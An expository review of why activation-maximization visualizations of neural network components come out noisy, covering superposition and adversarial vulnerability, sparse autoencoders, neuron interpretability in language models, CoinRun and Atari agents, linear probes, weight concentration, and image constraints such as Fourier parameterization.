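In a toy network, the researcher chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights. In a real network both are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe a simple version. For a layer's activations x, the SAE computes a longer list of numbers

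z = ReLU(Wx + b),

and uses them to rebuild the activations as x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero on any one input. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest zᵢ.

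If the layer stores sparse features in superposition, the dictionary should recover their directions, and activation maximization can then target each one. But the number of features the dictionary finds depends partly on the settings. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that solved three small logic tasks. With λ at 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as they enlarged the dictionary. With λ at 0.01, the count kept growing because the SAE split single features into finer and finer pieces.

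### Attacks on small networks

Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial examples, but called their evidence preliminary. They used their toy network's weights to calculate the most effective attack on each output, then took the most damaging of these attacks.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with an ordinary gradient attack. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. They varied the sparsity of the training data, which controls how many features a network stores. They then attacked each network by changing its inputs by 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

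Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard networks did. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one. Many robust networks also resisted attacks better than their feature count would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

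*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) turns the toy network into a classifier. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The correct label can therefore be recalculated after an attack, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

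If wⱼ and wₖ are the directions that the output layer reads for two classes, and the matrix Wₑ compresses the input, the best attack from class j to class k is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

It changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps the difference between these two, including classes unrelated to either. The attacks that gradient steps found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions. This close match is unsurprising because the network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of one class score minus the other, which a gradient attack is expected to follow.

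Removing the compression is a better test. With as many hidden dimensions as classes, the network represented every class at right angles to the others, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every budget. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced a single class to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though the researchers add that it is not necessary.

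They also tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starts. When the input numbers were independent of each other, only 5% of attacks transferred, because each network had arranged its classes differently. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, 98% transferred, because the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement. This makes the retraining test for noisy visualizations harder to interpret. An image that strongly activates a retrained copy might contain patterns that predict the label, or it might exploit overlaps that both networks share.

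### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on small photographs, with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. For each attack, they compared two profiles of how far each class score should move. They predicted one from the overlaps in the output layer and calculated the other from the change to the pixels, using the gradient. They left out the two classes involved in the attack, which would have matched automatically. The results for CIFAR10's ten classes were as follows.

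| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy on clean photographs | Correlation between the profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Overlap in the output layer strongly shapes attacks on a network with a tight bottleneck, but has little effect when there is a dimension for every class. A network without a narrow layer can still behave as if it had one. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. ImageNet classifiers may also be more affected by overlap than CIFAR10 ones, since ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 dimensions. But all of this concerns the output layer, where the directions are known, and hidden layers, which researchers most often want to visualize,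 remain largely untested.

Gorton and Lewis did examine hidden layers, using ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against perturbations of total length 0, 1, 3 or 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of four stages of each network. For the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other change that would lower the error.

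An SAE may have lower error on a robust network because the layer carries less information. A robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations may vary in fewer ways. If they all lay along one line, an SAE could reconstruct them perfectly with two features, whether or not the network had stored overlapping features.

They also counted the SAE features active on each image. In the last stage, the average was 126 for clean photographs, 351 after a many-step attack, and 128 after a one-step attack. In the stage before, the many-step attack raised it from 73 to 101. The increases under the many-step attack fit the interference explanation, in which an attack should work by activating many features a little. But an SAE trained on ordinary activations may also need more features to reconstruct any unusual ones, and Gorton and Lewis report no comparison with random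 noise of the same size.

They also acknowledge that they could change only robustness in ResNet18, whereas in toy networks they could change either superposition or robustness and observe the effect on the other. The experiments therefore cannot show what share of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

### The same sum without a shortage of room

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains the many small overlaps differently. In its theory, each input combines a few patterns from a large set, plus noise. The patterns are all at right angles to each other, so the layer does not have to make them overlap.

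Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent still produces fragile neurons in a two-layer ReLU network trained on such data. Every pattern correlates slightly with the label on average, so each training step moves every neuron's weights slightly towards all the patterns. A neuron that mainly detects one pattern therefore also acquires a tiny weight for each of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this accumulation a "dense mixture".

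A clean input contains only a few patterns, so the mixture adds almost nothing to the neuron's activation. An attacker can add a little of every pattern, and the contributions then add up as in Σδᵢεᵢ, but here εᵢ is a stray weight in the neuron rather than an overlap between two features. The trained network has nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and nearly zero accuracy under attack, even with unlimited training data.

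Adversarial training fixes this in their setting by removing the mixtures and leaving the main pattern in place. They call this feature purification and illustrate it with images of AlexNet's first-layer filters, trained on CIFAR10, before and after adversarial training. They also show deeper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-34. In ResNet-34, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to more than 42%, while most neurons' weights remained strongly correlated with their earlier values, so a modest change to many neurons can apparently make a network far more robust.

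Both theories predict similar visualizations, in which traces of unrelated patterns obscure the target pattern, but they differ on whether a wider layer would help. It would reduce superposition, because features would need to overlap less, but the mixtures in the other theory come from gradient descent and would form anyway. Gorton and Lewis also expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features that a layer stores, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li say it neither adds robust features nor removes non-robust ones.

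### Does a robust network have to store fewer features?

Bereska and colleagues tested the first of these predictions directly. They count "effective features" by taking each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over a dataset and computing

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activation and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, and a result above 1 means features have to share dimensions. On toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the weights.

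They then trained networks of different sizes adversarially on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR10. With only two classes, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every digit task, while those with 512 units gained features even with all ten digits. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many. Robustness therefore does not require fewer features. Adversarial training seems to add features when a network has spare capacity and reduce them when it doesn't.

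The apparent contradiction with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results may come from the difficulty of the task. Their networks had a similar architecture but had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found applies, that harder task would leave less room and lower the feature count. Nobody has checked this by applying both measures to the same networks.

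The findings are also consistent with the interference sum, because F depends on how activation is divided among features, not on the angles between them. A network could add features while reducing the harmful overlaps, or add them in a layer that still has unused dimensions. The results do rule out the simpler claim that adversarial training always works by reducing superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks because it discards the non-robust features. The paper uses Gorton and Lewis's 100-feature network, but multiplies the values of 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At each of four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones. The standard network dropped no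 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

The match is exact, but the design nearly guarantees it. The attack can change an input by up to 10% of the average input length, and the strong features make up nearly all of that length. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, this limit is about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so one attack can erase or fake about twenty weak features at once. The network also gains almost nothing from storing weak features under these conditions, since leaving one out adds at most 0.04 to the squared error. The labels "robust" and "non-robust" here mean strong and weak signals, and the network has no class to predict, so the result has little bearing on the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

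Elimadi also argues that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept. But the paper gives the interference matrix as WWᵀ, where W has 20 rows for hidden dimensions and 100 columns for features. The product is a 20 by 20 matrix that relates hidden dimensions to each other. Overlaps between features would be in WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. The formula may be a misprint, but if the program used it, the reported figures do not measure interference between features.

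An earlier experiment in the same paper is more informative because it gave every feature the same strength. Adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than standard ones at all four levels of sparsity. This supports Gorton and Lewis's finding for small, crowded networks, where Bereska and colleagues would expect it to hold.

### Neurons may be less mixed than they looked

Much of the interest in superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic neurons. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes that superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. Two neurons can represent two features at right angles without superposition, but if the features' directions are at 45 degrees to the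 neurons' axes, both neurons will respond to both features.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much early interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret, so the problem wasn't a lack of neurons. Cammarata also retracted a published example, found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to be spread over a set of dog neurons. No later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so it was not a hidden copy of the car feature.

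Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures come from neurons extending their range to related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, taking positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one role and how many weak activations are included.

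Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a consistent output although the inputs that trigger it have little in common. It adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

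These findings weaken the case that superposition causes noisy visualizations. The toy experiments show what happens when a layer is too small for its features, and InceptionV1's late layers were a leading example of this in a real network. If a better architecture makes a layer of the same size readable, there is less reason to assume that image classifiers resemble the toy networks.

However, they don't settle what an unconstrained search will find. In the example above, a photograph that contains the target gives the component a reading of about 1, and the 400 overlaps add at most a quarter as much. Anyone who looked at the component's strongest responses to photographs would correctly conclude that it has one role. Gradient ascent could still activate it through the 400 overlaps, because it can combine weak influences in ways that no photograph does. The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and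 Li would be just as hard to notice.

The evidence for clean neurons mostly concerns strong activations on ordinary text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its neurons on each token (a word or word fragment). The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so weak activations have little effect on ordinary text, but an attack is designed to make them add up. They may also matter more in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 models the same rise in loss and counted the neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

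Shone and Dunlap's result is about a neuron's output, whereas activation maximization searches over inputs. Many unrelated inputs can activate a neuron even if its output is perfectly consistent. A search on the "John" neuron might produce something about passwords, something about the Gospels or a mixture of the two.

Finally, activation maximization can also be applied to directions in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers have little superposition in their neurons but something like it in the residual stream, because compression is needed far more there and superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to work. If that is right, interference could affect visualizations of residual stream directions even in a model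 whose individual neurons are free of it.

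## Why do some components fail when others can be visualized?

Fragile patterns, network layout and interference can affect almost any component, yet activation maximization produces clear pictures of some components and static or blurs for others. Some components may fail because they are low-dimensional, meaning their behaviour depends on few directions. This can happen in three ways. The training data may have so little variety that a few simple cues are enough for the task. The component may be an output that sums up the whole input in one number, such as an estimate of how well a game is going. Or a few directions may dominate a layer's weights. The evidence is strongest for narrow training data and weaker for single-number outputs. For weights, it comes from research on attacks, not visualization.

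### A network trained on one game

The clearest case of narrow training data is the CoinRun network, for which activation maximization gave only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. A program lays out each level at random from the same small set of objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies. The network takes one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and outputs a value estimate, which predicts future reward, and a probability for each of nine actions. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the character will reach it.

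The researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. After about two billion time steps, the network failed only about 1 in 200 levels. For comparison, they ran the same gradient-based search on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, where it worked well even in a middle layer.

Strides and pooling are an unlikely cause. The researchers had replaced max pooling with a smoother kind and kept the pooling blocks from overlapping, partly to avoid grid patterns in the gradient. They also tried many changes to the search and the training, none of which noticeably improved the images:

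- They shifted the image at random between steps, by both larger and smaller amounts than before.
- They penalized extreme colours, such as pure black or pure yellow. This shrank the saturated area in the middle of the image but didn't otherwise help.
- They maximized other targets, including directions that combined several channels and the similarity to a real frame's activations.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures for its objects.
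- They added noise to the training frames, either separately for each pixel or in correlated patches.
- They tried adversarial training, but only briefly, so this result says little about whether a longer effort would work.

### What the blurred layer detects

Dataset examples showed what the blurred components detect, while gradient ascent did not. To choose the examples, the researchers ran a few thousand frames through the network and applied non-negative matrix factorization to the activations of the third convolutional layer. This method approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns with no negative parts. Each pattern is a direction in the layer, and the researchers looked at the patches of real frames that activated it most. Most of the 16 directions had a clear subject, such as a wall or the corner of a box, but a few were ambiguous.

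They then tested whether directions like these affect how the network plays. If v is a direction, multiplying the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes everything that layer would have read along v and leaves the rest unchanged. When the researchers removed a buzzsaw direction, the share of levels that the network failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Failures from enemies and other causes stayed below 0.2% each. Removing a direction for enemies moving left raised failures from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%.

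The edited network could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. But the layer clearly contained a buzzsaw detector that the network relied on, and the gradient-based search didn't reveal it.

Dataset examples can also mislead. The game displays the character's speed as shaded squares in the top left corner of the frame, and the coin direction responded strongly to a white square there as well as to coins. Finding the strongest example separately for each position in the frame revealed this, whereas a short list of top examples could easily have contained only coins.

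### Shortcuts that work only inside the game

"Understanding RL Vision" attributes the failed visualizations to visual shortcuts. A player can succeed at CoinRun without seeing very well, because a few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to identify each object. Such shortcuts work on the frames the game produces but behave unpredictably on the much wider range of images that gradient ascent can reach.

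Some of the network's mistakes fit this explanation. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, briefly raised the value estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook it for a coin. The estimate also fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. Atari agents also seem to depend on shortcuts, since their scores drop sharply on simplified versions of their games, while people's scores do not.

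A made-up example shows how a shortcut could produce a cloud of colour. Suppose that coins are the only yellow objects in a game. A component can then detect them by averaging

f = (red + green)/2 − blue

over a small patch, with each colour between 0 and 1. A coin with red 0.9, green 0.8 and blue 0.1 gives 0.75, and a grey wall gives 0. Gradient ascent raises red and green to 1 and lowers blue to 0, which produces a patch of pure yellow with no outline or markings. An ImageNet classifier could not rely on this rule, because lemons, school buses and goldfinches are yellow too. It has to use shape and texture, which then appear in its visualizations.

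In this example, the yellow patch is an accurate picture of the component, even though a person might expect a coin. But the clouds may also reflect arbitrary responses to colours that the game never displays, which nothing in training would have corrected. The researchers lean towards this second explanation but leave the cause of the extreme colours open. The retraining test described earlier could help settle the question, since only real shortcuts should also activate a new network's coin detectors.

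### Does more variety make features readable?

The most readable layer in the CoinRun network was the one that located objects. Object positions are also what varies in the game, since each level arranges the same objects differently. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops readable features for one kind of detail, such as objects or small shapes, if and only if its training data vary enough in that kind of detail. They reasoned that a network can memorize a narrow set of examples, so it doesn't need features that would work on others.

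To test this, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different values and training two networks for each. Two researchers then scored eight features from each network without knowing how many levels it had trained on. The average scores are below.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
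| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The rise is large, but the individual scores are noisy. At 100 levels, one researcher gave one network 52.5%, while the other three scores ranged from 3.75% to 15%. The scoring was also not fully blind, because a network that has memorized its levels produces unusually smooth graphs of the value estimate. The researchers stopped scoring once the trend looked clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

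The scores also come from an interface that combined dataset examples with attribution, not from activation maximization. Attribution here estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect made sense. Gradient-based visualizations failed even on the main network, which had trained on unlimited levels. Varied layouts therefore seem to have produced features that dataset examples could reveal, but they did not make activation maximization work.

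The researchers suggest that the search needs variety at a lower level, in colours and small shapes, because the gradient has to pass through the early layers. But randomly generated pictures of objects provided some of that variety and didn't help. They conclude that diversity may have to be judged relative to the task, since a network can ignore variety that the task doesn't require. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any failed visualization could then be explained by the task being too easy.

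Researchers do not appear to have repeated the CoinRun experiment directly. The closest later test, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used human participants to help measure the interpretability of nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets improved interpretability, and the newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones. This is evidence against the idea that more data always helps. It is weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied, and the CoinRun scores also plateaued after 30,000 levels.

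### Mixed results on Atari games

Earlier work on Atari games gave less uniform results, which suggests that narrow data is not the whole explanation. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released networks trained on 55 games and visualized some of their components. Each network has three convolutional layers and takes the four most recent frames as input, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels.

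Many first-layer components looked like edge detectors, though never as crisp as those of ordinary vision models. Such and colleagues suggest this may be because Atari games lack the visual complexity of natural images. Some deeper components also produced readable images. In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, the image for one third-layer neuron contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. Real frames activated this neuron most when the submarine was blinking because it had almost run out of oxygen. The image for another neuron was unclear, although dataset examples showed that the neuron responded when the submarine neared the surface. The researchers tuned the constraints on these images by hand, and they describe the results as initial.

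The network's outputs were harder to visualize. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action, which predicts the total future reward if the player takes that action. For Seaquest, neither maximizing nor minimizing the Q-values gave an interpretable image. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had the same problem with the outputs of their own DQN. They tried blurring, penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels, and random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping, but still got fooling images that looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the network's features were "not complex enough" for the method to work.

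Rupprecht and colleagues then kept the search close to real game frames. They used 10,000 frames from the game to train a second network, a generator, to turn 100 numbers into a frame. The search adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels. The resulting frames were readable and exposed a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest. Whichever action's value the search maximized, it often produced frames with little oxygen, even though surfacing was the only sensible action in them. When the researchers watched the agent play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

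The generator supplied much of what made these frames readable, so the frames don't show that the DQN itself contains detailed pictures of submarines. They can also leave out things the network uses. To test this, the researchers let agents play using only the generator's reconstructions of each frame. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert.

### Outputs that sum up a situation in one number

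The Atari results suggest that Q-values may be hard to visualize even when other parts of the same network are readable. Such and colleagues found a suggestive contrast between DQN and Rainbow, a more sophisticated version of DQN. Rainbow predicts a probability for each of many possible amounts of future reward, instead of one Q-value per action. In Seaquest, the image for an output representing a low reward appeared to show the submarine's location and the seabed.

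One reason could be that a Q-value merges situations that have little in common. If a player is certain to earn 5 points in one situation and has an even chance of earning 0 or 10 in another, the expected reward is 5 in both, so the Q-value is the same even though the predicted probabilities differ. A search for the highest Q-value can combine anything that predicts reward, such as a nearby target, a full oxygen meter or an absence of enemies, and the result need not look like any one of them.

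However, the comparison used one representative network of each kind and showed one output from each. Rainbow also differs from DQN in other ways, so something other than its probability outputs may have made the image readable.

The number of different situations that raise an output may matter more than the fact that the output is a single number. Every component that activation maximization can target has a single number as its activation, and Simonyan and colleagues got recognizable objects from the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, so a single-number output cannot be enough to cause the problem. Unlike the images that raise a value estimate, those that raise a class score tend to share a visible subject.

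Linear probes allow a closer look at this. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as "car", from the activations h of one layer. Its output is v·h plus a constant, where v is a direction in the layer. In *Probing the Probes*, researchers trained probes for 148 concepts on a late layer of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with 50 images that contained the concept and 50 that didn't. To visualize a probe, they searched for the image x that maximized

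h(x)·v / ‖h(x)‖,

which rewards activations that point in the direction v, however strong they are. Optimizing this directly often gave high-frequency artefacts. When the researchers rotated, scaled and cropped the image at random between steps, they got images with recognizable features of the concept.

Similar transformations had failed on the outputs of Atari networks. A probe's output and a Q-value are both single numbers, so the contrast suggests that the network's training images matter more than the type of output. The artefacts also aren't evidence that probes are unusually hard to visualize, since direct optimization often produces static for ordinary neurons in ImageNet classifiers too.

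The readable images also revealed that the probes had learned more than the intended concepts. The image for the "car" probe seemed to contain roads and vegetation. To measure how much a probe relied on such surroundings, the researchers collected images without cars that the probe had labelled as cars. They then trained a second probe to detect these images, using no pictures of actual cars. They repeated this for all 148 concepts. On average, the second probes classified 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

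The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. At that value, about 38% of the ordinary probe's squared length lies along the direction of the second probe. Subtracting this shared part from the "car" probe made roads and vegetation much less prominent in its visualization.

Narrow data is again part of the cause, this time in the probe's training set. ResNet50 was trained on more than a million varied photographs, but each probe was trained on only 100 images and took far more than 100 activations as input. Many different directions could therefore separate those images perfectly, including ones that relied on the background. Training with outlines of the objects made the probes rely more on the objects, and their visualizations of boats, for example, contained less water.

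### Layers dominated by a few directions

A network can also be low-dimensional because of its weights. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) argued for an older version of this idea, that a classifier is fragile because it bases its decision on far fewer numbers than it receives. A longer paper, *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019), called this the "feature compression" hypothesis. Its example is a network that reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to ten scores.

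To make a network classify a 3 as an 8, an attacker needs only the part of the change from 3 to 8 that affects the numbers the network computes. Xie and colleagues proved that if a random linear function reduces N inputs to M numbers, this part is about √(M/N) times as long as the full change. With 784 pixels and ten scores, that is about a ninth. Random noise would have to be roughly as long as the full change to have the same effect, because most of it is in directions that don't affect the scores.

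The same reasoning suggests why a visualization can look incomplete, since gradient ascent doesn't add anything that the network ignores. But it does not explain why some networks are easier to visualize than others. An ImageNet classifier reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 scores, so √(M/N) is about 0.08. By this measure it compresses its input slightly more than the digit classifier, yet activation maximization often works on ImageNet classifiers. Real networks are also neither random nor linear.

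*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) focuses instead on how the weights within each layer are distributed. A layer's weight matrix W stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, ... measure how much. The largest singular value is the layer's maximum gain, the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights.

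Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and its squared weights sum to 1. If all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1/√100, so the maximum gain is 0.1. If only four are non-zero and those four are equal, each is 1/√4, so the maximum gain is 0.5. A random change of length 1 typically produces an output of length 0.1 in both layers. Concentrating the weights in four directions therefore leaves the response to random noise the same but makes the response to the worst-case change five times as large.

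Barsbey and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the maximum gain:

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) × √h/k × ‖W‖_F.

Here ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, h is the width of the layer, and k is the number of dominant singular values. ε is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside those k, and β measures how far the smallest of the k falls below the largest. In the example, the limit is exactly 0.1 for 100 equal singular values and 2.5 for four, well above the true gain of 0.5 for four. A higher limit does not prove that the gain is higher, so the experiments are stronger evidence than this formula.

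The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits and pushed its weights towards fewer directions while keeping the sum of their squares fixed. Accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the layer's activations more, relative to their original size. The theory also covers layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight. In tests, adversarial training made such networks more robust overall, but those with more concentrated weights remained more fragile. They were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on many images.

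All of this concerns attacks, and its application to visualization is an inference. Suppose that a component reads the layer's output along a direction r, so that f(x) = r·Wx. The gradient is then

∇f(x) = Σ σᵢ(r·uᵢ)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the input direction that the layer stretches by σᵢ, and uᵢ is the output direction it produces. If only four singular values are non-zero, every component that reads from this layer has a gradient made from the same four patterns. Their visualizations should therefore resemble each other. Many features would also have to share those four directions. If 100 features were spread evenly over them, the interference formula implies that the target would account for only 4% of the rise in its own reading.

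But this argument doesn't explain why the images are noisy. If the four patterns were smooth, the visualizations would be smooth mixtures of them. Concentrated weights would produce noise only if the dominant directions were themselves fragile, high-frequency patterns.

Researchers could extend the digit experiment to test this by training several image classifiers on the same varied photographs, concentrating the weights by a different amount in each, and visualizing the same class outputs. Since the training data and the type of output would stay the same, any loss of readability would be evidence that the weights were responsible.

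## Can constraints on the image remove the noise?

Constraints can remove most of the visible noise, and some newer ones produce recognizable pictures even for large networks on which older ones did poorly. But a constraint works by excluding images that the component responds to, so the stronger it is, the more of the picture may come from the constraint rather than the component.

Most constraints fit one formula. Instead of maximizing the activation f(x) alone, the search looks for

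x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to exclude, and λ sets its strength.

### What the simpler constraints exclude

The simplest penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours but not static. With this penalty, the best image for a linear unit is still a rescaled copy of its weights, even if the weights look like static.

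Total variation penalizes fine detail by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of 100 pixels, an invisible pattern that alternates between 0 and 0.02 has a total variation of 1.98. A single sharp edge from black to white has a total variation of only 1, so it gets a smaller penalty. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken fine detail that the component really detects, such as fur. Some researchers therefore blur the gradient instead of the image, which lets fine detail build up if the gradient keeps adding it.

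Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The search then maximizes the average of f over these transformations, which excludes patterns that work only in one exact position. For example, averaging over shifts of zero and one pixel turns the 1, 2, 1, 2 pattern that a stride of two produces into 1.5 everywhere, so the grid disappears.

These methods make small patches of the image look more natural but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, do little for its overall structure. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or the search may have failed to assemble one. On the CoinRun network and the outputs of Atari networks, constraints of this kind produced no readable images.

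### Changing the path but not the maxima

An image can also be written as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The Fourier transform F converts pixels into waves, and its inverse F⁻¹ converts them back. The method in *Feature Visualization* adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and gives low frequencies more weight:

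x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

Here z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w holds a fixed weight for each wave, and ⊙ multiplies them one by one.

This is a linear change of variables, x = Bz, where B is an invertible matrix. The gradient with respect to z is Bᵀ∇f(x), so one step changes the image by

ηBBᵀ∇f(x),

instead of η∇f(x). Because B is invertible, every image is still reachable, and an image that is a local maximum in one set of variables is also a local maximum in the other. The noisy maxima therefore remain. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, explain that changing the variables is equivalent to preconditioning, a standard way to speed up a search by transforming its gradient.

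The weights change the search's path. If one wave has weight 1 and a much finer one has weight 1/100, BBᵀ makes steps in the finer wave 10,000 times smaller. A run of a few hundred steps may then end before fine patterns have built up. If the function has many peaks, the search may also end up at a different peak.

With equal weights, BBᵀ only rescales the gradient, so plain gradient ascent follows the same path as it would without the change of basis. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each variable separately, so even an unweighted change of basis alters their path. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier basis with suppressing noise, but the algorithm they print has no weights and uses plain gradient steps. Any improvement should therefore come from the random transformations it also applies.

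### Why newer networks needed something else

Fourier weights and random transformations worked well on GoogLeNet and VGG, two image classifiers from 2014. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same approach fails on ResNets and vision transformers, however many transformations are added. The researchers averaged the frequencies in visualizations of all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a vision transformer. These images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, unlike those for VGG.

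Fel and colleagues suggest that the weights stop working when a network is very deep, because high frequencies eventually get through. This is consistent with the algebra above, in which the weights slow fine patterns down without excluding them. But depth may not be the reason, since newer networks also differ from VGG in how they shrink the image. The failure also isn't total. Zhu and Cangelosi obtained red and black spots for the "ladybug" output of both a ResNet and a vision transformer, although they found the transformer's images more abstract and diffuse.

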